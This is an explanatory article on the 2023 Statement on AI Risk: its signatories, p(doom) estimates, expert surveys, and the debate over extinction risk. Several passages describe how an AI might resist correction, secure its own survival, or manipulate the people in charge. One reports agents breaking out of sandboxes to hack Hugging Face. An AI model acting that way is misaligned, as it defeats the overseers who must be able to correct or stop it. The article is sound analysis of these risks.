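# The May 2023 Statement on AI Risk and Its Signatories

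## How the Statement was made and who signed it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Hundreds of people signed this 22-word statement, including the two most-cited computer scientists and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction here means the death of all humans. The statement contains no probability, no date and no explanation of how AI might cause extinction. It also leaves open who should mitigate the risk, as DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

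The fear behind the Statement concerns future systems more than the chatbots of 2023. Shortly before the release, CAIS discussed an argument by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which DW summarised. Bengio expected AI systems, which had mostly pursued goals in closed settings such as chess and Go, to start pursuing them through actions in the real world. He saw four ways a system's goals could clash with human interests. A malicious person might give it a harmful order. Its makers might specify its goal badly. It might pursue a harmless goal through intermediate goals that do people too much harm. And in the longer run, something like natural selection might favour systems that act to secure their own survival.

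A four-sentence preamble above the Statement gives two aims. The first is to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, since people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about them. The second is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that they know. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory privately worry about extinction, but all stay silent because each believes the other nine would laugh. An anonymous survey would tell them how many colleagues worry, but not which ones, and nobody could be sure who else had read it. A public list of names, released on one day with wide press coverage, shows who is worried and lets readers be confident that others have seen it too.

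### Spring 2023 and the single sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter (the Pause Letter) calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) noted when the Statement came out. Bill Gates did not sign the Pause Letter either, because he did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything, but he later signed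 the Statement.

The Pause Letter had shown that many people were worried, but it tied the worry to a demand, so anyone who disliked the demand had no way to register the worry alone. Some people also still found the subject absurd. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist* that April, Krueger (2023) opened with the White House press secretary laughing at a reporter's question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth, then asked why more experts were not speaking up.

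The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) credits David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, with the idea of using one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. The wording came from CAIS, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Krueger, by then a professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had "initiated" the Statement. He said that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic", and researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it.

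Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told several reporters that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who disagree about which dangers matter most and what to do about them. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he told the *New York Times* a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He added to *Fortune* that people "might object to small details". Suppose that a letter makes five unrelated claims and that four in five experts accept each of them. Only about a third of the experts (0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent) would accept all five and could sign in good conscience, compared with 80 per cent for a letter with a single claim. Real opinions on AI are not independent of one another, so the actual loss would be smaller, but every added claim can only remove signers.

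The drawback is that each signature is less informative. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the company heads, since signing committed them to nothing that could limit their options. Hendrycks hoped the sentence would inspire others to think about policy.

CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The text then reached the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Hendrycks described the result to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns about AI risk only in private. That fits Krueger's account of a taboo, but both men organised the effort, and neither estimated how many people had been keeping quiet. Some people had already spoken publicly. Bengio and Russell had signed the Pause Letter, and two weeks before the Statement Altman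 had told a US Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong".

The Statement was released on the day of a US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, and DW reported that the timing was deliberate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was more strongly worded than the Statement, with a headline that said top scientists were warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories signed only the Statement's single sentence, which places AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without comparing the size of the two risks.

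### Checking and publishing the names

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed each signature by e-mail or through personal contact. In 2024, the sign-up form on its *Statement on AI Risk* page had fields for a name, title, affiliation and work e-mail address, and a checkbox labelled "I am an AI scientist". CAIS then sent a verification message to the work address.

A confirmed signature did not guarantee a place on the list. Soon after the release, a reader complained on an online forum that new names seemed to have stopped appearing at least a day before the announcement, so a well-known person who signed on request might not find their own name. He added that academics would gain more from learning who at their own institution had signed than from seeing Hinton's name. A person helping the organisers replied that CAIS had been adding names since the launch and gave three reasons for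 the delay. CAIS first had to decide who met its bar for publication, because the organisers thought the list would carry more authority if it included only names above a certain level. Some signers had overlooked the verification e-mail, and some submissions looked as if they might be fake. The person did not say what the bar was.

The published total therefore counts only the signatories CAIS selected, not everyone who wanted to sign. Comparing it with the 30,000 names on the Pause Letter would not show how much support each had.

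### The make-up of the list

Journalists reported more than 350 signatories on 30 May 2023. A copy of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* page from the next day has about 375 names. CAIS had listed about 160 of them under "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest under "Other Notable Figures". By October 2024, the date of the latest full count, the page had about 690 names, roughly 310 of them AI scientists. The table separates some of the early names from later ones.

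| Group | On the list by 31 May 2023 | Added by October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI professors | Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley), Andrew Barto (Massachusetts) | Moshe Vardi (Rice), Philip Torr (Oxford) |
| Company heads and staff | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI), Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Kevin Scott (Microsoft) | Wojciech Zaremba (OpenAI), Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (xAI) |
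| Chinese and Russian institutions | Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Andrey Gavrilov (Novosibirsk) | Hongwei Qin (SenseTime), Albert Efimov (Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence) |
| Philosophers | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Toby Ord | Peter Singer, Hilary Greaves |
| Nuclear, pandemic and climate specialists | Angela Kane (former UN disarmament chief), Stephen Luby (infectious diseases, Stanford), Alan Robock (climate science, Rutgers) | Allison Macfarlane (former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) |
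| Politicians | Kersti Kaljulaid (former president of Estonia), Audrey Tang (Taiwan's digital minister) | Ted Lieu (US Congress), Baburam Bhattarai (former prime minister of Nepal) |

Most of the AI scientists on the list of 31 May were academics, with about a hundred of the 160 holding professorships. Google and Google DeepMind together supplied nearly forty names, OpenAI fifteen, Anthropic ten (two of them professors with a second post there) and Microsoft two. People from these companies made up about one in six of the early signatories. They were disproportionately prominent in the coverage, partly because CAIS placed three chief executives directly below Hinton and Bengio.

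The figure of 310 "AI Scientists" is not an exact count of AI researchers. The category includes a director of marketing science at Meta and an engineering executive at a meditation company, while Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), is listed under "Other Notable Figures", as is Altman. The tick box on the form may partly explain this.

The early list included about twenty philosophy professors and about a dozen people who work on nuclear weapons, epidemics or climate. The second group matters because the Statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which these people know about. But the group is small, and the list also includes professors of art, music and exercise science, so signatories can't have needed knowledge of any of the three risks to be listed. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, told Meyer why he had signed even though doing so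 might draw attention away from his own cause. He said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges".

A week after the release, the Center for AI Safety counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. The few Chinese signatories held senior positions. Ya-Qin Zhang was dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng directed a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

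By October 2024, at least one name was no longer on the list of signatories. Des Browne, a member of the British House of Lords, had been on it on 31 May 2023. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had second thoughts about the wording soon after signing, was still listed.

Five signatories come up often in the debate that followed. Geoffrey Hinton, who is listed first, was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto when he signed and still is. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and led Mila, the AI institute there. He is still a professor at the university, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

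The other three ran companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was chief executive of Google DeepMind and later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive. All three still held these posts in early 2026.

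### Who was absent

A person can be missing from a list like this because nobody asked them, a message went unanswered, their employer objected, or they disagreed. For most absentees, the public record does not show which reason applies.

The absence of Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, drew the most comment, since he was the only one of the three Turing laureates of 2018 not to sign. Roose wrote that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday". LeCun had already publicly dismissed such warnings as "AI doomism", so he probably did not sign because he disagreed, although neither Roose nor the press release mentions an invitation. The Center for AI Safety itself pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed, though by October 2024 the list included two Meta employees, one of them a research scientist.

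Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, responded to the statement within a week in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He wrote that he respected the scientists who had signed it but did not share their fear.

Elon Musk's absence is harder to explain. He had signed the Pause Letter and had warned about AI for years, yet he was not on the list at release or in October 2024, by which time two co-founders of his company xAI were. Meyer noted his absence without giving a reason. The Decoder, in *Existential risk* (2023), noted that Gary Marcus was also missing. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had signed the Pause Letter and had just urged the US Senate to regulate AI. Both men had backed a stronger demand two months earlier, so their absence is poor evidence that they thought the risk was small.

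## What a signature says about the probability of extinction

A signature on the Statement is very weak evidence of how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. People who put the chance at 1% or at 80% can both sign sincerely. Someone who puts it at zero should not sign, but at least one well-known signatory seems to have signed by mistake despite holding that view.

### The wording

Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, the term many AI researchers often use when they discuss the worst risks. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems ran the world and people lived on with no say in it, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The difference can greatly affect probability estimates. In April 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of most people dying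 within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at about 20%, but the chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period at nearly 50%.

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety conflated extinction with other threats from AI. It cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future as evidence that the public shared the signatories' concern. Some of those Americans may have been thinking of threats to jobs or democracy.

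The phrase "from AI" doesn't specify what AI would have to do. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported that Hinton shares Bengio's worry about harmful intermediate goals, which Hinton thinks could lead an AI system to want to get rid of people even without a bad actor. But a terrorist group that used an AI system to design a virus could also cause extinction "from AI", and a signatory might worry only about that.

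An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI also depends on how large a part AI has to play. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, raised this problem in March 2023 in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He expected AI to be part of everything civilisation does from this decade on, so it would be involved somehow in any collapse, and the survivors could still argue about how much it had mattered. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) would play "a central causal role" in human extinction, but put the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far higher.

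Calling something a "global priority" is a judgement about where effort should go. It depends on how much the effort would help and what resources it would take, as well as on the probability of extinction. Someone can therefore sign the statement while thinking extinction unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fire although very few expect one.

"Alongside" could mean that the risks are about the same size, or only that they belong in the same class. The press release's headline, with its "on Scale with Nuclear War", favours the first meaning. In the release, Hendrycks said that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". AI could need that much effort even if the two risks differed in size, for instance because governments had so far done much less about AI.

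### Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier's signature is a good test of this reading because he explained what he thought he was signing. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the press coverage had surprised him and that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the Statement as putting AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something to take seriously without panicking. He had thought that society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

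Schneier's understanding of "alongside" was reasonable, and close to what Hendrycks said about effort. But he missed that the sentence assumes there is a risk of extinction, just as "fixing the hole in the roof should be a priority" assumes there is a hole. So a signatory who reads carefully accepts that the probability is above zero and high enough to justify serious effort. He accepted neither. He does worry about AI catastrophes, particularly where software controls physical machines, but the Statement is about extinction.

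It is hard to say how many other signatories read the statement as he did. If a security expert could overlook the word "extinction" in a 22-word sentence, some of the others probably did too. The number of signatures is therefore at best an upper limit on how many signatories believed in the risk when they signed.

Some people who were more worried about AI had the opposite complaint, that listing it next to nuclear war understates the danger. They argued that nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas extinction allows no second attempt. Others doubted that recovery was so likely, since earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal and oil. The complaint is fair if "alongside" means equal in size, but it is weaker against the exact wording, which describes pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks" and uses the word "extinction" only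 for AI.

### Expected deaths

A person who thinks extinction unlikely might still sign because of the expected deaths, which are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the covid pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number in normal years. By this measure, a 0.18% chance of extinction, or about one in 550, is as bad as a pandemic that is certain to kill 15 million people, and a 1% chance is more than five times worse.

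The result depends on the time span, which people often leave out when they give a probability. Covid caused about 7.5 million excess deaths a year over those two years. A 2% risk of extinction comes to about 1.6 million expected deaths a year if it is spread evenly over a century, well below the covid rate, and 16 million if it is spread over a decade, about twice the covid rate.

A large number of expected deaths also doesn't show that effort would help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this question after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is right if the risk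 falls by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls by a thousandth of its own size, from 10% to 9.99%, the expected gain is 820,000 lives. Either reduction would justify a research institute, but someone has to show that the institute's work would produce it, which is much harder than calculating the expected number of lives saved.

The figure of 164 million counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while a pandemic that killed 15 million would barely change how many people ever live. Those who give weight to future people therefore think extinction is far worse than 8.2 billion deaths. Others think that never being born harms nobody, so they would consider the figure roughly right.

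The statement does not address what AI might prevent. Aaronson thought the AI race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". A person can hold that view and still agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority.

The argument's most serious weakness is that nobody has measured the 2%. Multiplying by 8.2 billion makes almost any probability look important. Even a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,200 expected deaths, and anyone can think up a disaster that nobody can show to be less likely than that. If the true risk is 0.02% instead of 2%, expected deaths fall to 1.6 million, about a ninth of the covid figure, and the ranking reverses, so the argument works only if people can tell a risk of 2% from one of 0.02%.

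### What signatories have estimated

Researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Several prominent signatories have given one, or at least responded when asked for one.

| Signatory | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% | Extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI |
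| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values | 100 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
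| Dan Hendrycks | December 2023 | Over 80% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Demis Hassabis | February 2024 | Above zero, no number | Not defined | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20%, or over 50% on his own impression alone | Existential threat from AI | None given |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | Above zero, no number | Not defined | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades |

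*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes Bengio's figure and Amodei's from 2023 in its case for halting work on AI that far surpasses humans. Hassabis thought the risk worth researching very carefully, and Altman called it big enough to take seriously. Krueger, who had the idea for the Statement, has given a figure of 75%.

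Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they are answers to different questions. The outcome Amodei estimated could happen without anyone dying. Legg's estimate, unlike Ord's, was conditional on human-level AI already existing.

In 2024, Hinton said his own impression was that the risk exceeded 50%, but he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to account for the views of people who thought it lower. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but averaging his 10–20% with those people's estimates counts their views twice.

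Bengio based his estimate on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. He also thought it more likely than not that such AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least 25%, so he must have lowered the result for some other reason, perhaps to allow for attacks that fail. His estimate includes misuse by people, which is one more reason not to read it as a forecast about rogue machines.

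Some estimates have risen. Hendrycks's rose from about 20% to over 80% in the two years before December 2023. Amodei settled on the top of his earlier range. Aaronson's estimate seems to have risen sharply, from 2% in 2023 to 5–50% in October 2026, but the later range covers all kinds of ways humans might doom themselves with AI as one of the causes, so much of the increase could come from the broader question.

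Hinton's 10% estimate has hardly changed, but he now thinks the danger is closer, which makes his warning much more urgent. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview.

These numbers drew a lot of criticism in autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The software engineer Jake Gold objected that people would take this for an expert estimate. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) wrote that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) joked that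 people who find the question too tangled to think through can always make up a number. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's 10–20% "not grounded on science".

Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He said that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. But a bus company can estimate that chance from its past crashes, and Hinton has no comparable record to use. He had acknowledged this to the BBC, saying that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate. In the same interview he dismissed a figure of only 1% as silly, which is hard to reconcile with that concession.

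Gold is right that estimates of extinction risk have no track record. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check hundreds of earlier forecasts, but nobody can do that for extinction. That is a reason to treat p(doom) as a rough report of how worried someone is. People who put the risk near zero have no track record either, so its absence doesn't favor a low number.

### Surveys of experts

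Signatories chose to sign, and CAIS then chose whose names to publish, so the list cannot show what share of experts agree with the statement. Surveys are somewhat better for this. In the largest, conducted in 2023, the research project AI Impacts questioned thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years was 5%. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. Scher and colleagues note that when asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

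So the typical respondent thought such a catastrophe had a low but far from negligible probability, and could have signed the Statement without contradiction. But the answers are more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller and more recent survey, which was e-mailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents held both views. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

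Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could switch off, and the other saw it as more like an agent, likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first group tended to know less about the ideas of AI safety research. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help, but the survey can't show that knowing less makes people less concerned, because people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

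The 77% is weak evidence about the whole field because the response rate was only 10%, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship he belonged to, but they made up only 9% of the sample. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the others must have agreed too. The question was also about what AI researchers should worry about, and agreeing that they should worry is a weaker claim than saying that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

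### A forecasting tournament

Unlike these surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI with the Statement's other two risks. From June to October 2022, its organisers brought together experts on each risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and earned rewards for persuading one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives rounded totals for all causes.

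| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction, and about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. This supports the complaint that comparing AI to nuclear war understates the risk of extinction from AI. But the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 820 million people.

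Combining the two columns gives a rough estimate of expected deaths. If each extinction kills 8.2 billion people and every other catastrophe kills the minimum of 820 million, the superforecasters' figures imply about 46 million expected deaths from AI and 38 million from nuclear weapons. These are close enough that "alongside" would be justified even if it meant equal in size. The experts' figures imply about 320 million for AI and 106 million for nuclear weapons. The estimates are rough because they mix medians from separate questions and because the catastrophes could kill far more than the minimum.

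The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that the participants had barely moved towards each other after months of debate and millions of words, and that they disagreed most about AI. People who specialise in AI risk may have entered the field because they were already worried, which would push the experts' figure up. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and it is unclear how well that skill carries over to extinction by 2100. Both groups finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

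## The main objections and the replies to them

Critics raised four main objections in 2023: that extinction from AI is not urgent, that nobody can say how it would happen, that talk of it distracts from present harms, and that company heads signed out of self-interest. Critics raised most of these again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

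### Not urgent

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, published their objection on the day of the release. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), they allowed that recent progress might have made a rogue AI system more likely to wipe out humanity. They still did not think that preventing this was a global priority:

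1. A global priority must be urgent as well as important.
2. Runaway AI is a way off, because it needs a scientific advance that nobody can foresee.
3. People who misuse AI will be able to do any given harm well before a rogue AI system could.
4. So preventing extinction by AI is not a global priority, and more urgent AI risks should come first.

They thought most signatories already believed premise 2. They wrote that a signatory who really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should want the data centres shut down. Anyone who thought the danger was further off should give more weight to growing inequality and the loss of freedom, which governments could start to reduce at once.

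A technologist on sabbatical to study the subject replied within days. He disputed premise 2 by pointing to signatories who expected human-level AI fairly soon, including Hassabis (within a decade) and Hinton (within twenty years). He added that urgency also depends on how hard a problem is. If a flood is due in twenty years and the dam takes fifteen years to build, work has to start within five. So a signatory can consistently think the danger is distant and the work urgent. However, nobody knows how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, which weakens this reply.

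Premise 2 looks much weaker in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. Bengio had predicted this kind of real-world action in 2023. Even LeCun, who thinks that current AI mostly reproduces human knowledge, now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. Killing everyone is still far harder than breaking into a company's computers, and AI may need a breakthrough before it could do so. But Hinton now thinks the danger may be ten years away or less, so Lazar and his co-authors could no longer assume that he considers it distant.

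Premise 3 is right about most harms, since plenty of people already want to steal, spy and defraud. It is less convincing for extinction, because hardly anyone wants to kill every human being, including themselves, whereas a rogue AI system might have no such reason to hold back. Someone who accepts premise 3 could still sign the statement, since extinction "from AI" can include misuse by people.

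A stronger version of premise 3 holds that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness or malice, so societies can address these failings and largely ignore AI takeover. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) replied that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They added that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to an AI system far more capable than people.

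### No mechanism

Andrew Ng wrote in his letter of June 2023 that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. The objection behind this runs:

1. A danger deserves to be a global priority only if someone can explain how it would come about.
2. Nobody has explained how AI could kill everyone.
3. So extinction from AI does not deserve to be a global priority.

Ng promised to ask people who disagreed with him, and that month he talked to Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they discussed how AI researchers need to reach a consensus on the main dangers, as climate scientists had. Hinton said that without one, other people could pick whichever expert opinion suited them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they write, which matters because a system that only repeats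 patterns seems less likely to outwit people.

CAIS did describe how AI could cause a catastrophe. In a June 2023 overview, Hendrycks and two colleagues sorted the risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations and rogue AI. Races can cause harm indirectly, by pushing developers to skip precautions. To illustrate malicious use, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. An engineered disease that spreads from person to person is a more plausible cause of extinction, though, because chemical weapons kill only locally.

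The rogue AI route has more steps. It starts with two of the problems Bengio listed, a badly specified goal and harmful intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. The system then becomes far more capable than people, perhaps by improving itself, and successfully resists their attempts to correct it. So premise 2 is false if it means that nobody has offered an explanation. Critics can fairly say that the explanations lack detail, especially about the last step, in which everyone dies. Defenders often reply that a novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. That is true, but the comparison assumes that AI will be both much stronger than humanity and opposed to it, which is what the critics doubt.

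Ng reported back that October in his newsletter, The Batch (2023). People had told him that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found these accounts "frustratingly vague" and compared them to the fear that radio signals from Earth might lead aliens to wipe us out.

Two months later, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) described giving GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, telling it to cut carbon emissions and pointing out that humans cause most of them. Over many attempts, GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that the probability of a misaligned AI wiping us out by accident was "vanishingly small". The test is weak evidence for that, because it covered only one model and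 a function that was obviously catastrophic. He also wrote that current models knew to obey the law by default, but the Hugging Face break-in makes that claim hard to extend to their successors.

Ng thought that deliberate misuse of AI for bioweapons deserved more study. But he doubted that AI would help an attacker much, because if it speeds up a step that takes 10% of the work, at least 90% remains. The arithmetic is right, but total effort may be the wrong measure. An attacker who cannot do one essential step will fail no matter how much work goes into the others, so help with that step alone could make the attack possible.

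Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, attacked premise 1. He argued that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. In December 2023, Ng had told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing extinction within a century were also roughly one in ten million.

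If Ng is right, the risk is about as low as Price would accept. But Ng has to be extremely sure of his estimate. If there is even a 1% chance that he is wrong and the real risk is 1%, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. Ng complains that other people's accounts are vague, which is a good reason to find them unconvincing but not enough to justify such a low estimate.

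But Price's example partly supports Ng. Engineers warned NASA before the *Challenger* launch in 1986 that cold could make the booster rockets' seals fail, and managers overruled them. Those engineers could name the part and the temperature. Price replies, correctly, that experts often have to rely on rough, contested probabilities. But the less they can say about how a disaster would happen, the more the case depends on trusting their judgement.

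LeCun makes a different argument, that people would prevent the disaster. In 2023 he said that human-level AI was years if not decades away, and Digital Trends reported that he called the idea of it escaping our control "preposterously ridiculous". Verdict reported that he told the BBC developers wouldn't build a system if they realised it was unsafe. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity and that progress was too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

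Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. They thought the checkpoints before superhuman AI exists were real, though people disagree about which ones matter. They put little trust in later ones, such as switching the system off, because the system might manipulate the people in charge.

LeCun's comments on the 2026 incidents make his position harder to defend. He told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked, that their sandboxes (closed test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is probably right that better design would have prevented the incidents. But his argument relies on developers recognising an unsafe system and stopping in time, and by his own account some leading developers can't build a proper sandbox.

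### Distraction

The distraction objection was the most common one in 2023, and it has the most evidence to test it against. It runs:

1. The attention, money and political effort available for AI risks are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from harms that AI already does.
3. Those harms are real and extinction is speculative, so present harms should come first.
4. So talk of extinction makes things worse.

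Versions of the distraction objection differ in whom they blame. Swoboda and colleagues recount that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also trace the fear to a family of ideologies, including longtermism, which they accuse of putting an imagined far future ahead of people alive today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a version from poorer countries, where misinformation campaigns, such as those in Kenya, had done damage even before chatbots.

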